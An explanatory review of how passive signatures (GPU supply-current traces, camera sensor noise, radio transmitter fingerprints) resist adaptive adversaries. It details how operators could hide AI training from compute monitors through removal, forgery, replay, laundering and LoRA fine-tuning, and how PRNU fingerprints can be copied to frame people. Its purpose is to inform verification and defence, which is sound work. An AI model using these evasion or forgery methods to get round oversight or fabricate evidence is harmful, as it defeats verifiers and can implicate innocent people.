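# How Well Passive Forensic Signatures Hold Up Against Adaptive Adversaries in AI Verification

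## What a passive signature is and who tries to defeat it

A passive signature is a trace that a device or computation leaves without anyone deliberately embedding it. The light-sensitive cells of a digital camera differ slightly from one another, so every photograph the camera takes carries the same faint pattern of noise. Small flaws in a radio transmitter's circuits distort its signal in a way that varies from unit to unit. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, draws current in a pattern that depends on the program it runs. Forensic examiners have long used sensor noise to match photographs to cameras. More recently, researchers in AI governance have proposed using power draw and similar traces to check what the owners of large AI clusters do with their chips.

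The designer of a planted signature, such as a watermark or a log that a device signs with a cryptographic key, can build protection into it. Sensor noise, a passive signature, was not designed to resist tampering, and no cryptography ties it to the photograph that carries it. But passive signatures exist on equipment already in the field, and a checker can often collect them without the suspect's help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measures a GPU's current from outside for that reason. A keyed detector is somewhere in between, because the trace is passive but the detector depends on a secret that only the checker holds, so a cheater cannot easily work out which features it uses.

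In AI verification, the operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier checks the operator's claims without trusting them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls the operator the prover. The declared work is what the operator says its chips are running, and anything else it runs is hidden compute. The verifier may read on-chip telemetry, such as the power, temperature and utilisation figures that the chip reports through software. Or it may use an off-chip sensor, a meter or probe that the verifier owns and keeps physically separate from the chip. In many schemes, the verifier compares the new signal with a reference, a set of known recordings or images. It can also use re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared work again to see whether it gives the declared result.

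### Four ways to defeat a signature

Removal means erasing the signature. Someone can process a photograph until its noise no longer matches the camera. An operator can disturb the timing of a training run until the regular rhythm fades from the power trace.

Forgery means producing a false signature. A cheater can add the noise pattern of somebody else's camera to a picture that camera never took. An operator who controls the telemetry software can report fabricated power readings.

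Replay means reusing a genuine signature recorded earlier. A cheater can present an old photograph from the right camera as one taken today. An operator can record telemetry during honest work and send it again while the chip trains a model.

Laundering means passing a file or activity through a process that gives it an innocent signature. A cheater can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, so that the new file carries a real camera's noise. An operator can mix a little training into a lot of ordinary model serving, so that accurate readings look innocent.

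These attacks call for different defences. A fresh random number in each signed report exposes a replay but doesn't help against laundering, where every reading is genuine. The difficulty of evasion also depends on what the verifier looks for. A classifier learns from labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work, so the operator only has to avoid looking like the forbidden kind. A signature check, in Kimpson's term, flags anything that departs from recordings of the declared work, so hidden training has to look like that specific work. This is harder, but the operator can also target the reference recordings, because training that slips into them becomes part of what the check accepts.

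### Detection rate, false alarms and ROC area

A detector gives each piece of evidence $x$, say five seconds of current, a score $s(x)$, and flags it when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Two numbers describe how well that works:

$$D(\tau)=P\big(s(x)>\tau \mid \text{violation}\big),\qquad F(\tau)=P\big(s(x)>\tau \mid \text{honest work}\big).$$

$D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. The right balance depends on who is monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company that does not want to accuse its customers.

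Plotting $D$ against $F$ for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of honest work, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The area is convenient because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this can also make it misleading. For example, a detector that catches nothing until the false-alarm rate reaches 1 per cent, and everything beyond that point, has an area of 0.99.

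Whether that detector is useful depends on how often the verifier checks. A monitor that scores every five seconds of current judges each chip 17,280 times a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would flag honest work about 173 times per chip per day. A verifier watching a thousand chips would get about 173,000 false alarms a day, too many to investigate. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector with the 0.99 area finds no violations. One remedy is to ignore single flags. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

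### When the suspect adapts

Most detectors begin life on cooperative data: photographs by people who never gave sensor noise a thought, or GPU jobs whose owners had nothing to hide. Accuracy on such data is an average over cases that nobody chose in order to fool the detector. An adaptive adversary knows how the check works and changes behaviour to pass it. The average then stops mattering, because the cheater picks the case. If $A$ is the set of all evasion strategies that still get the forbidden work done, the number a verifier needs is

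$$D^{*}(\tau)=\min_{a\in A} D_a(\tau),$$

where $D_a$ is the detection rate against strategy $a$. No experiment can try all of $A$. The lowest rate that a study finds is therefore, sampling error aside, a ceiling on $D^{*}$, and a cleverer cheater may do better.

As a partial remedy, Rahman and Tajdari train their classifier on all but one family of evasion strategies, test it on the family left out, and repeat for each family. This simulates encountering a previously unknown kind of evasion. Another partial remedy is a positive control, in which the verifier stages a known violation to check that the monitor still raises an alarm. This can reveal that the monitor no longer detects training in general, but it does not test disguises the verifier did not think to stage.

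A white-box adversary has the exact detector, including its internals. The main advantage is that the adversary can try a thousand disguises in private and deploy the one that scores lowest, whereas someone who has to guess at the detector risks exposure with each attempt. Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier's detection rate fell to 43 per cent against the worst white-box attack, describe white-box access as a disaster scenario in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty between rival states, it may be closer to the normal case. Each side would want to inspect any monitoring equipment before letting it into its data centres, and keeping the detector secret from a party that has vetted it would be difficult.

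A cheater's control over the system matters as much as their knowledge. A cloud tenant rents GPU time and controls only its own programs, while the cloud company reads the telemetry. An operator that owns the machines controls all the software on them, including the software that reports the telemetry. In both cases, most disguises slow the hidden work down, so a fair account of an evasion gives the slowdown alongside the detection rate.

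### Training and inference on a GPU

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. In each step, the chip first does a forward pass, running a batch of examples through the model and measuring the error. The backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how the error would change with each weight. Finally, the optimiser update moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

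The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, and the reason lies in matrix multiplication. For a layer that computes $Y=XW$, with inputs $X$ and weights $W$, the forward pass needs one matrix product. The backward pass needs two:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}W^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=X^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y},$$

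where $L$ is the error. The previous layer needs the gradient for $X$; the optimiser needs the one for $W$.

Inference, the use of a finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Neither phase has a backward pass or an update. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, much like a forward pass in training. Decode spends much of its time waiting for memory and tends to draw less power.

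Training uses about three times as much energy per token as a forward pass alone. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a constraint that no disguise removes. An operator can shift the energy around or train less, but cannot train with as little energy per token as inference uses. The arithmetic is right, but a power meter does not count tokens, so a chip that serves three times as many tokens can use as much energy as one that trains. The constraint helps a verifier who also knows how much legitimate work the chip did, or who can identify individual training steps from the shape of the trace.

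Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the task harder. It is a way of fine-tuning, that is, of training an existing model further for some purpose. The original weight matrix $W$, of size $d\times k$, stays frozen, and the training changes only two thin matrices that add a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},$$

with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the operator trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, under 1 per cent. The optimiser update shrinks accordingly, and so does the backward pass, because the chip no longer computes the gradient for the frozen $W$. What remains looks more like inference.

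### Whether the reading is real

Even a perfect detector is unreliable if the operator can fake the evidence it receives. A hardware root of trust is a tamper-resistant component whose keys and code the operator cannot change, and which other guarantees depend on. An attestation is a signed statement from such a component about what a device is or what it is running. With both in place, a chip could sign its own power readings, and a verifier could distinguish them from numbers fabricated by the operator's software.

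The protection depends on keeping the key secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a chip that attests to its own location. Anyone who extracts its private key can make the chip appear to be anywhere. An off-chip sensor does not depend on the operator's chip, but the verifier must then prevent the operator from tampering with the sensor.

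### Why anyone wants to check AI workloads

Much of the interest comes from rules that apply above a certain amount of computation, on the theory that the size of a training run roughly indicates the risk from the resulting model. From October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than $10^{26}$ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to the federal government, which relied on the developers' own counts.

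A data-centre GPU that sustains $5\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 6,300 years to reach $10^{26}$ operations, and ten thousand of them would need between seven and eight months. An operator with 100,000 such chips who hid training in 5 per cent of their time would reach the same total in about fifteen months, not counting any compute lost to disguising the training. So a verifier has to worry about small fractions of a large cluster as well as whole clusters.

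The more ambitious plans concern agreements between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments may refuse to limit their own AI projects if they cannot check that rivals do the same. They split verification into showing that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist. Passive signatures help mainly with finding undeclared uses, and they supply only part of the assurance in the paper's six-layer scheme. One possible agreement between states would pause training but let inference continue. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this with capping training at an agreed limit, which is probably harder to verify but would allow some training. To verify a pause, verifiers must be able to tell training from inference on a chip whose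 operator may try to hide the difference.

Arms control negotiators have had to deal with an ambiguous passive signal before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recounts that the talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. AI negotiators would have to make the same sort of judgement even if they knew a signature's false-alarm and detection rates.

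No US federal or state law in force in early December 2026 required anyone to verify what a developer's chips were computing, and international agreements that would require it were still proposals. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 applies above $10^{26}$ operations, and JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. An earlier draft of the bill called for independent audits from 2030, but a California State Assembly analysis lists that requirement among the provisions dropped to meet objections. Illinois does require independent audits, but of developers' compliance programmes, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase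 of AI regulation* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that two further California laws, signed in September 2026, define a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems. Neither the Illinois audits nor the California ones require an auditor to measure a chip. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission above $10^{25}$ operations.

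The Chip Security Act, a bill under consideration for the annual defence package, is the closest thing to a hardware rule before Congress. It would require a way to confirm where exported AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is aimed at smuggling. Rahman and Tajdari observe that registering and locating chips is not enough unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

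## Camera fingerprints and how copies of them are caught

The noise pattern in a camera's photographs comes from tiny manufacturing flaws, which make each light-sensitive cell read slightly too high or too low. The error grows with the light, so a cell that reads 1 per cent high adds one grey level to a pixel of brightness 100 and two to a pixel of brightness 200. Forensic examiners call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. It differs even between cameras of the same model, as *Photo Response Non-Uniformity Extraction and Detection* explains, so an examiner who has a suspect's camera can test whether it took an incriminating picture. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) mentions child sexual abuse images as a case where such a test matters.

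Researchers have been publishing attacks on PRNU, and defences against them, since at least 2010. Their work shows how a passive signature holds up once people have a reason to fake it.

### Matching a picture to a camera

The examiner starts by separating the noise from the scene. A denoising filter $F$ produces a smooth version of the image $I$, and subtracting that version leaves the noise residual:

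$$W = I - F(I).$$

(In this section $W$ and $F$ have nothing to do with a model's weights or the false-alarm rate.) All of the arithmetic happens pixel by pixel. Most of the residual is random noise and scraps of the scene that the filter missed, and the fingerprint is a small part of it. If $K$ is the fraction by which each pixel reads high or low, and $\theta_i$ is everything else, the residual of picture $i$ is roughly

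$$W_i = I_i K + \theta_i.$$

One picture reveals little about $K$, because $\theta_i$ swamps it. So the examiner takes several pictures from the camera and picks, for each pixel, the $K$ that makes the total squared error $\sum_i (W_i - I_i K)^2$ as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_i W_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}.$$

The random part changes from picture to picture, so it mostly averages out and $K$ remains. Bright pictures get more weight because the pattern is stronger in them. Blank scenes, such as a blue sky, give the cleanest estimate because they have very little detail for the filter to miss.

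To test a questioned picture, the examiner multiplies $\hat K$ by the picture's brightness, which gives the noise that the camera ought to have left. The examiner correlates this with the picture's actual residual, then slides one over the other and correlates them again at every other offset. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) compares the best match with the rest:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho_{\text{peak}}^2}{\text{average of } \rho^2 \text{ at offsets away from the peak}},$$

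where $\rho$ is the correlation. If the camera took the picture, the two patterns line up at one offset only and the score is high. The usual threshold is 60, which means that the peak correlation is about 7.7 times as strong as a typical correlation at a wrong offset. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, trace that number to a validation on over a million images from 6,896 cameras. It gave a false-alarm rate of $10^{-5}$ and a detection rate of 97.6 per cent. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and covered 150 camera models, according to *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*.

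### False matches that nobody planned

If the correlations away from the true match were pure Gaussian noise, a score of 60 would turn up by chance less than once in ten million comparisons, even with a search over every offset of a 12-megapixel picture. The measured rate is much higher, at one in 100,000, presumably because real photographs share patterns that don't come from the sensor. Phones have made this far worse because their software merges several exposures, sharpens edges and blurs backgrounds, and phones with the same software can end up with the same artificial pattern. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) warned of this early in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*.

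Vázquez-Padín and colleagues estimated a fingerprint from one Samsung Galaxy S10 and compared it with pictures from other phones in the S9 and S10 families. For the international versions, most pictures scored above the match threshold of 60 whichever phone took them, so the fingerprint could not tell the phones apart. In the mid-range Galaxy A5 series, most scores were above 10,000 for matching and non-matching phones alike. When they estimated the fingerprint from raw images, which skip the phone's processing, false matches on the S series fell to zero at the same threshold of 60, and the test still recognised 94 per cent of one S10's own pictures. But the examiner needs the phone itself to take raw images, and the mid-range models cannot save them.

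The sensor's pattern is still present beneath the artificial one. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, tested 30 recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max with one version of Apple's software, they had to raise the PCE threshold from 60 to 1,527 to hold false alarms at 5 per cent, and the test then recognised only 11.2 per cent of true matches. They then scored each picture by its PCE against the suspect's phone minus its average PCE against other phones of the same model and software version, which carry the same artificial pattern. This raised detection to 93.8 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. On the Google Pixel 10 Pro, detection rose only from 50.8 to 60 per cent.

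The correction isn't ready for court. Loison and colleagues had at most six phones in each group, and they note that a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for casework. Their method also assumes that the phone that took the picture is among the candidates, whereas an examiner usually has one suspect phone and needs to know whether it took the picture.

AI-generated pictures can also produce false matches, even though no camera sensor took them. Image generators leave their own patterns, and Klier and Baier tested whether these could be mistaken for a phone's fingerprint. They compared 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 phones. Every ChatGPT picture scored above 60 against every phone, as did 61 per cent of the Firefly comparisons. Klier and Baier warn that someone could generate an abusive image to accuse an innocent person, and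 the standard procedure might wrongly confirm that the person's phone took it.

The cause was an anomaly in the corner of the generated images. When Klier and Baier cropped everything to the central 512 by 512 pixels, the false matches disappeared. But the true matches they checked after cropping compared AI pictures with the fingerprint of their own generator, and those scores are very high. A genuine phone match may not survive cropping as well, because for a given strength of correlation the PCE grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the crop keeps about 2 per cent of a 12-megapixel picture. A real match would need a full-frame PCE of about 2,800 to stay above 60. Cropping would also not remove a deliberately copied fingerprint, because the copy covers the whole frame.

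### Copying a fingerprint on purpose

*Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, 2010, with a fuller version in 2011) examined how a forger could frame an innocent camera owner. The forger collects photographs from the victim's camera, estimates $\hat K$ with the same formula that an examiner would use, and adds a scaled copy of the pattern to a picture from another camera, so that the victim's camera appears to have taken it. This is known as the fingerprint-copy attack.

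A forger can estimate the fingerprint without touching the camera, because the formula needs only ordinary pictures from it, such as those the victim has posted online. Pictures of a blank sky work better, but a few dozen ordinary ones give a usable estimate. The forger can also study the examiner's test, since Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint* page offers the detector to anybody as Matlab and Python code. In practice this is close to white-box access, although the examiner's estimate of the fingerprint will differ a little from the forger's.

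### The triangle test

The defence relies on a flaw in the forger's estimate. Substituting $W_i = I_iK + \theta_i$ into the formula for $\hat K$ gives

$$\hat K = K + \frac{\sum_i \theta_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i^2}.$$

The second term is what remains of the random noise in the stolen photographs. Averaging shrinks this noise but does not remove it, so when the forger pastes $\hat K$ into a new picture, the remaining noise is pasted too. The forged picture then shares some random noise with each stolen photograph, which two genuine pictures from the same camera would not. *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González, 2022) treats the same leftover noise as a privacy problem, since a published fingerprint reveals a considerable amount about the photographs used to estimate it.

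Goljan and colleagues turned this into the triangle test. The victim first makes a clean fingerprint from new photographs that the forger cannot have used. The examiner then takes the residuals of an old photograph and the questioned picture, and correlates each with the clean fingerprint and the two with each other. If the fingerprint is all that the two pictures have in common, the correlation between their residuals should be about the product of the other two correlations, with an adjustment for how bright and dark areas overlap in the two scenes. It is higher if the forger used the old photograph to copy the fingerprint.

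Suppose that each residual has a correlation of 0.1 with the fingerprint. For an innocent photograph, the correlation between the two residuals should be about $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. A correlation of 0.1 also implies that the random noise in the photograph has about 99 times the power of the fingerprint. If the forger averaged $N$ stolen photographs of similar brightness, each one leaves $1/N$ of its noise in the copy, and the correlation becomes

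$$0.01\left(1+\frac{99}{N}\right).$$

With 20 stolen photographs this is 0.06, six times the expected value. With 100 it is 0.02, and with 1,000 it is 0.011, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between photographs. Real pictures don't fit this idealised case exactly, but they show the same trend. Goljan and colleagues forged six Flickr pictures using 20, 50 and 100 stolen photographs and compared the results with 669 innocent ones. The gap between stolen and innocent photographs narrowed as the forger used more stolen ones. Detection was also lower for a picture in which overexposed sky covered 27.6 per cent of the area, probably because saturated pixels carry almost no fingerprint.

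The examiner needs the stolen photographs because one side of the triangle is the correlation with a stolen photograph's own residual. If the examiner tests only photographs that the forger did not use, every value is as expected and the forgery looks genuine. The examiner doesn't need to know which photographs the forger stole, since the test can pick them out of a larger collection. But some of them must be in that collection, and a victim who has deleted old posts may not be able to supply them. Goljan and colleagues also considered a forger who borrows the camera, takes some pictures and erases them before returning it, in which case the victim would never have had copies.

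The examiner can run the triangle test without any of the stolen photographs if the forger uses the same copied fingerprint in two pictures. Both pictures then contain the same leftover noise, so the examiner can test one forgery against the other. A forger who wants a convincing case against somebody may well produce several pictures.

### Geradts's simulated cameras

Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute released open software in November 2026 that lets examiners try both the fingerprint-copy attack and the triangle test on their own procedures. He also ran 100 simulated trials, each with two artificial sensors, A and B (Geradts, 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*). In each trial, a simulated forger estimated A's fingerprint from 10 of its images and added it to an image from B, with just enough strength to reach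 a PCE of 60.

Compared with the originals, the forged images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of fidelity, of 59.2 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 0.3 grey levels on a scale of 255, which is invisible. An examiner who relied on the PCE alone would have attributed all 100 forgeries to camera A.

Geradts's version of the test doesn't use a clean fingerprint. It takes the questioned image $Y$ and every pair of images $i$ and $j$ in the pool, multiplies the three correlations among their residuals, and keeps the largest product:

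$$T=\max_{i<j}\; r_{Yi}\,r_{Yj}\,r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between the residuals of images $a$ and $b$.

To judge whether $T$ is suspiciously large, the examiner also computes it for a cohort, here 20 images from unrelated cameras. The score $z$ is the distance between the questioned image's $T$ and the cohort's median, divided by a measure of the cohort's spread. The average $z$ was 51.7 for forgeries and 0.9 for innocent images, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.999. With a threshold of about 6.9, the test caught every forgery at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With a threshold of about 10.2, it caught 99 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

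Statisticians often treat $z = 3$ as clearly abnormal, because only about 0.13 per cent of a normal distribution lies above it. In the trials, 13 per cent of innocent images scored above 3, and one reached 16.1. Geradts concludes that the examiner must set the threshold from the cohort's scores, not from a textbook value. Like the correction that Loison and colleagues use for phones, this method compares the questioned picture with cases where the answer is already known. The cohort also has to be out of the forger's reach, just as a GPU monitor's reference recordings have to be free of hidden training.

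With simulated sensors, the experimenter knows for certain which camera took each image. But the images were only 128 by 128 pixels, about one 740th the size of a 12-megapixel photograph. They showed smooth scenes and lacked a real camera's compression and colour processing. Geradts warns that the thresholds will not carry over to casework. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also based on a single image out of 100.

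Two further features of the trials make the 0.999 close to a best case for the defence. First, the innocent images all came from camera B, so they didn't carry A's fingerprint and the PCE had already ruled them out. In a real case, the examiner would run the triangle test on pictures that pass the PCE, and would need to tell a forgery from a genuine photograph by camera A. A genuine photograph also correlates with the pool, so its $z$ is likely to be higher than those of the innocent images in the trials. Goljan and colleagues compared stolen with unused photographs from the victim's own camera, which is closer to the real problem. Second, the simulated examiner had exactly the 10 images that the forger had used, and the forger made no attempt to avoid the triangle test. Geradts deliberately left evasive refinements out of the software.

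### Adapting to the test

In 2017, Li, Luo and colleagues had already developed a version of the copy attack that leaves fainter traces of the stolen photographs in the forgery, described in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*. They tested it on 2,900 images from four cameras, one belonging to the victim and three to the forger. When the forger had 300 stolen photographs and a camera of the same model as the victim's, the triangle test recognised 67 per cent of the stolen photographs under the original attack and 7 per cent under the new one. At the weaker of two attack strengths, 77 to 96 per cent of the new attack's forgeries passed the camera test, compared with 90 to 100 per cent of the original's. At the stronger setting, nearly all forgeries passed with either attack.

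An examiner who only wants to know whether a picture is a forgery doesn't have to identify each stolen photograph. The pooled triangle test, from the 2011 paper, combines the evidence from many photographs into one decision. It held up better against the new attack, but Li and colleagues still measured average drops in detection of 10, 22 and 30 percentage points when the forger had 100, 200 and 300 photographs. Even an examiner who had exactly the stolen set caught on average under 88.3 per cent of forgeries made from 200 or more photographs, compared with over 95.9 per cent for the original attack.

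Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi (2018), in *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack*, found a weakness in the way the pooled test added up its evidence. For each photograph $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the actual and the expected correlation, and $\sigma$ its usual spread. The original pooled test in effect sums $(d_i/\sigma)^2$, so a correlation that is too low counts as much as one that is too high. But a stolen photograph pushes the correlation up. Barni and colleagues therefore keep the sign:

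$$V=\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(d_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{\sigma}\right)^2 .$$

This makes a big difference when the forger has averaged many photographs, each of which leaves only a faint trace. Suppose that 1,000 stolen photographs each raise the correlation by a tenth of its usual spread. The sum of plain squares rises by about 10, but its random variation is about 45, so the change is too small to detect. The signed sum rises by about 160, with a random variation of about 55. In the hardest experiment, the forger used all 1,000 public photographs from the victim's camera, and the images were 1,024 pixels square. The signed test caught 95 per cent of forgeries at a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, while the original test caught 8 per cent.

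Barni and colleagues assumed that the victim knows the entire public set, and they made their forgeries with the original copying method, not the 2017 version. Still, their result means that a forger gains less by collecting more photographs, provided the victim has kept them all. This seems a reasonable demand for somebody who posted the photographs from their own account, but it would be harder to meet if friends had reposted them or the forger had obtained private messages.

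### Removal and learned copies

Erasing a fingerprint doesn't require anyone else's photographs. In 2010 Goljan and colleagues considered it difficult to suppress the original camera's trace, and thought a forger might as well skip the step because the examiner would not have the forger's camera to compare. AI editing tools have since made erasure easy for people who want to disown their own pictures. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) includes a test of inpainting, in which a model fills in part of a photograph. Standard inpainting destroyed the PRNU match because the model rebuilds the whole picture and loses its finest noise. Copying the original pixels back outside the edited area restored the match there exactly.

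The same work found that adding artificial noise with realistic statistics does not recreate a particular camera's pattern, so a forger still needs a victim's photographs to frame that person. But anyone can remove the pattern from their own photographs, so a missing fingerprint is weak evidence that a different camera took a picture.

Neural networks may also remove the forger's dependence on simple averaging. *SpoC* (Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to insert a camera's traces into computer-generated images. These images fooled systems that identify camera models and systems that detect generated images, including some not used in training. *Neural noiseprint transfer* (Elliethy, 2023) used a similar approach against camera-model identification and against tools that locate edited regions. Both methods imitate traces shared by all cameras of a model, so neither alone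 frames a particular owner. Geradts cites a 2025 paper that extends the transfer to PRNU, with both real photographs and AI-generated images as carriers.

The triangle test works because each stolen photograph enters the forger's average with a weight the examiner can calculate and use to predict how much extra correlation to expect. A trained network does not combine its source images by any such formula, and Geradts expects the link between the forgery and individual photographs to be weaker. No test as easy to explain as the triangle test yet exists for copies made this way. Examiners could train a network to spot them, but Geradts notes that such detectors tend to work only on the techniques they were built for, and that examiners may have trouble getting a court to admit a verdict they cannot explain.

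## Radio transmitter fingerprints and impersonation

Radio transmitters, like cameras, carry passive signatures because no factory can make two identical circuits. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (Abanto-Leon, Bäuml and colleagues, 2020) traces the use of these signatures back to the Vietnam war, when people analysed radio signals to tell friends from foes. More recent interest is in access control. A Wi-Fi device identifies itself by an address that software can change, and many small sensors lack the power for public-key cryptography, whereas a fingerprint takes no extra power from the device.

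### How a transmitter marks its signal

A digital radio signal combines two waves of the same frequency, called the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. They should be a quarter of a cycle apart, and the transmitter encodes its message by varying their strengths. If the circuit amplifies one component more than the other, or the two are not quite a quarter of a cycle apart, the signal has an I/Q imbalance. The oscillator that sets the frequency runs a little fast or slow, which causes a carrier frequency offset. At 2.4 GHz, an error of 10 parts per million is 24 kHz. The oscillator also jitters at random, and this phase noise is stronger in some units than in others. When a transmitter switches on, its output climbs to full power over a brief transient whose shape depends on the hardware.

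Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, write a Bluetooth signal with several of these errors as

$$x[n]=\big(I[n]+jQ[n]\big)\,e^{j(2\pi f nT+\theta)},$$

$$I[n]=(1-a)\cos\!\big(\phi[n]-\tfrac{p}{2}\big)+c_I,\qquad Q[n]=(1+a)\sin\!\big(\phi[n]+\tfrac{p}{2}\big)+c_Q.$$

Here $n$ counts the samples, $T$ is the time between them, and the angle $\phi[n]$ carries the message. The carrier frequency offset is $f$, and $\theta$ is a constant phase error. The I/Q imbalance has a strength error $a$ and an angle error $p$, while $c_I$ and $c_Q$ are constant offsets that leak in from the circuit. All six of these errors are zero in a perfect transmitter. Two more numbers describe errors in how $\phi$ swings from one bit to the next, so the model describes the whole fingerprint with only eight numbers.

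The receiver first enrols each permitted device by recording its signal. It then either stores the measured errors as a reference or trains a neural network on the recordings. When a device later tries to connect, a receiver with stored references measures the new signal and accepts it if its distance from the reference is below a threshold. A neural network instead assigns the signal to one of the enrolled devices. Both methods work well when there is no adversary. Abanto-Leon and colleagues told five Samsung phones of the same model apart with 96.5 per cent accuracy, and they cite a 2008 system that distinguished 130 identical Wi-Fi devices with over 99 per cent accuracy.

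### The claim that copying would be hard

In *Wireless Physical-Layer Identification*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) contrasted fingerprints with network addresses, which malware can easily change, and wrote that the physical feature "cannot be modified without significant effort". This was why fingerprints interested them, but they did not test the claim. They tested how reliable fingerprints are for honest devices. With the receiver 10 centimetres from a set of small sensors, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) was 0.3 per cent. At 6 metres, with obstacles blocking the direct path, it was 32 per cent, even after they had recorded a new reference there. With the old reference, the receiver rejected every genuine signal.

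By then there was already evidence that attackers could reproduce these signals. Gerdes, Mina and Daniels (2012), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating the Security of Physical-Layer Identification Systems*, argued that it was no longer enough to assert otherwise. They cited two attacks on a Wi-Fi fingerprinting method. The receiver accepted 98 per cent of the signals generated to match a genuine device in one attack and 75 per cent in the other. In the more successful attack, the receiver was a laboratory analyser that took 40 billion samples a second, about 300 times as many as the attacker's programmable radio, which took 128 million. The genuine transmitters were the same type of radio as the attacker's, which probably made them easier to imitate.

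A system based on turn-on transients resisted impersonation better. Attackers could replay the transients over a cable, but over the air they succeeded only from the genuine device's location.

Gerdes and colleagues also asked how cheap a signal generator could be and still defeat a given system. For one fingerprinting method, they calculated that a generator with a much lower sampling rate and resolution than the receiver's would be enough. Their model favoured the attacker by ignoring distortion between the attacker and the receiver. But equipment has also become cheaper. Abanto-Leon and colleagues note that programmable radios able to forge fingerprints cost from a few hundred to a few thousand euros, and that modified firmware lets some ordinary Wi-Fi chips shape their signals too.

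### Impersonation in practice

Abanto-Leon and colleagues attacked a Wi-Fi check that identified transmitters by small phase errors across the channel's many narrow frequency bands (subcarriers). Their radio adjusted its errors to match the victim's, which it could measure from a single overheard packet, encrypted or not. They sent 1,000 packets from each of several places in an office building. At 2.4 GHz the impersonation worked from every location, although less often through a reinforced concrete wall 30 centimetres thick. At 5 GHz no signal arrived from three locations. They concluded that the attack works wherever the attacker is in range of the access point.

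Neural networks can make impersonation easier. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used six programmable radios in a laboratory, with no direct path between any of them: four legitimate devices, an access point, and an attacker about 2 metres from the access point. Replaying recorded signals succeeded 95.96 per cent of the time. The attacker could also impersonate a radio without copying its hardware errors. When it sent the same repeated frame that the legitimate radios had used in training, the network attributed 98.06 per cent of its signals to one legitimate radio. When the frame contents were random, the most common attribution fell to 48.03 per cent. The network had probably learned the access point's surroundings and the pattern of the frames along with the hardware errors.

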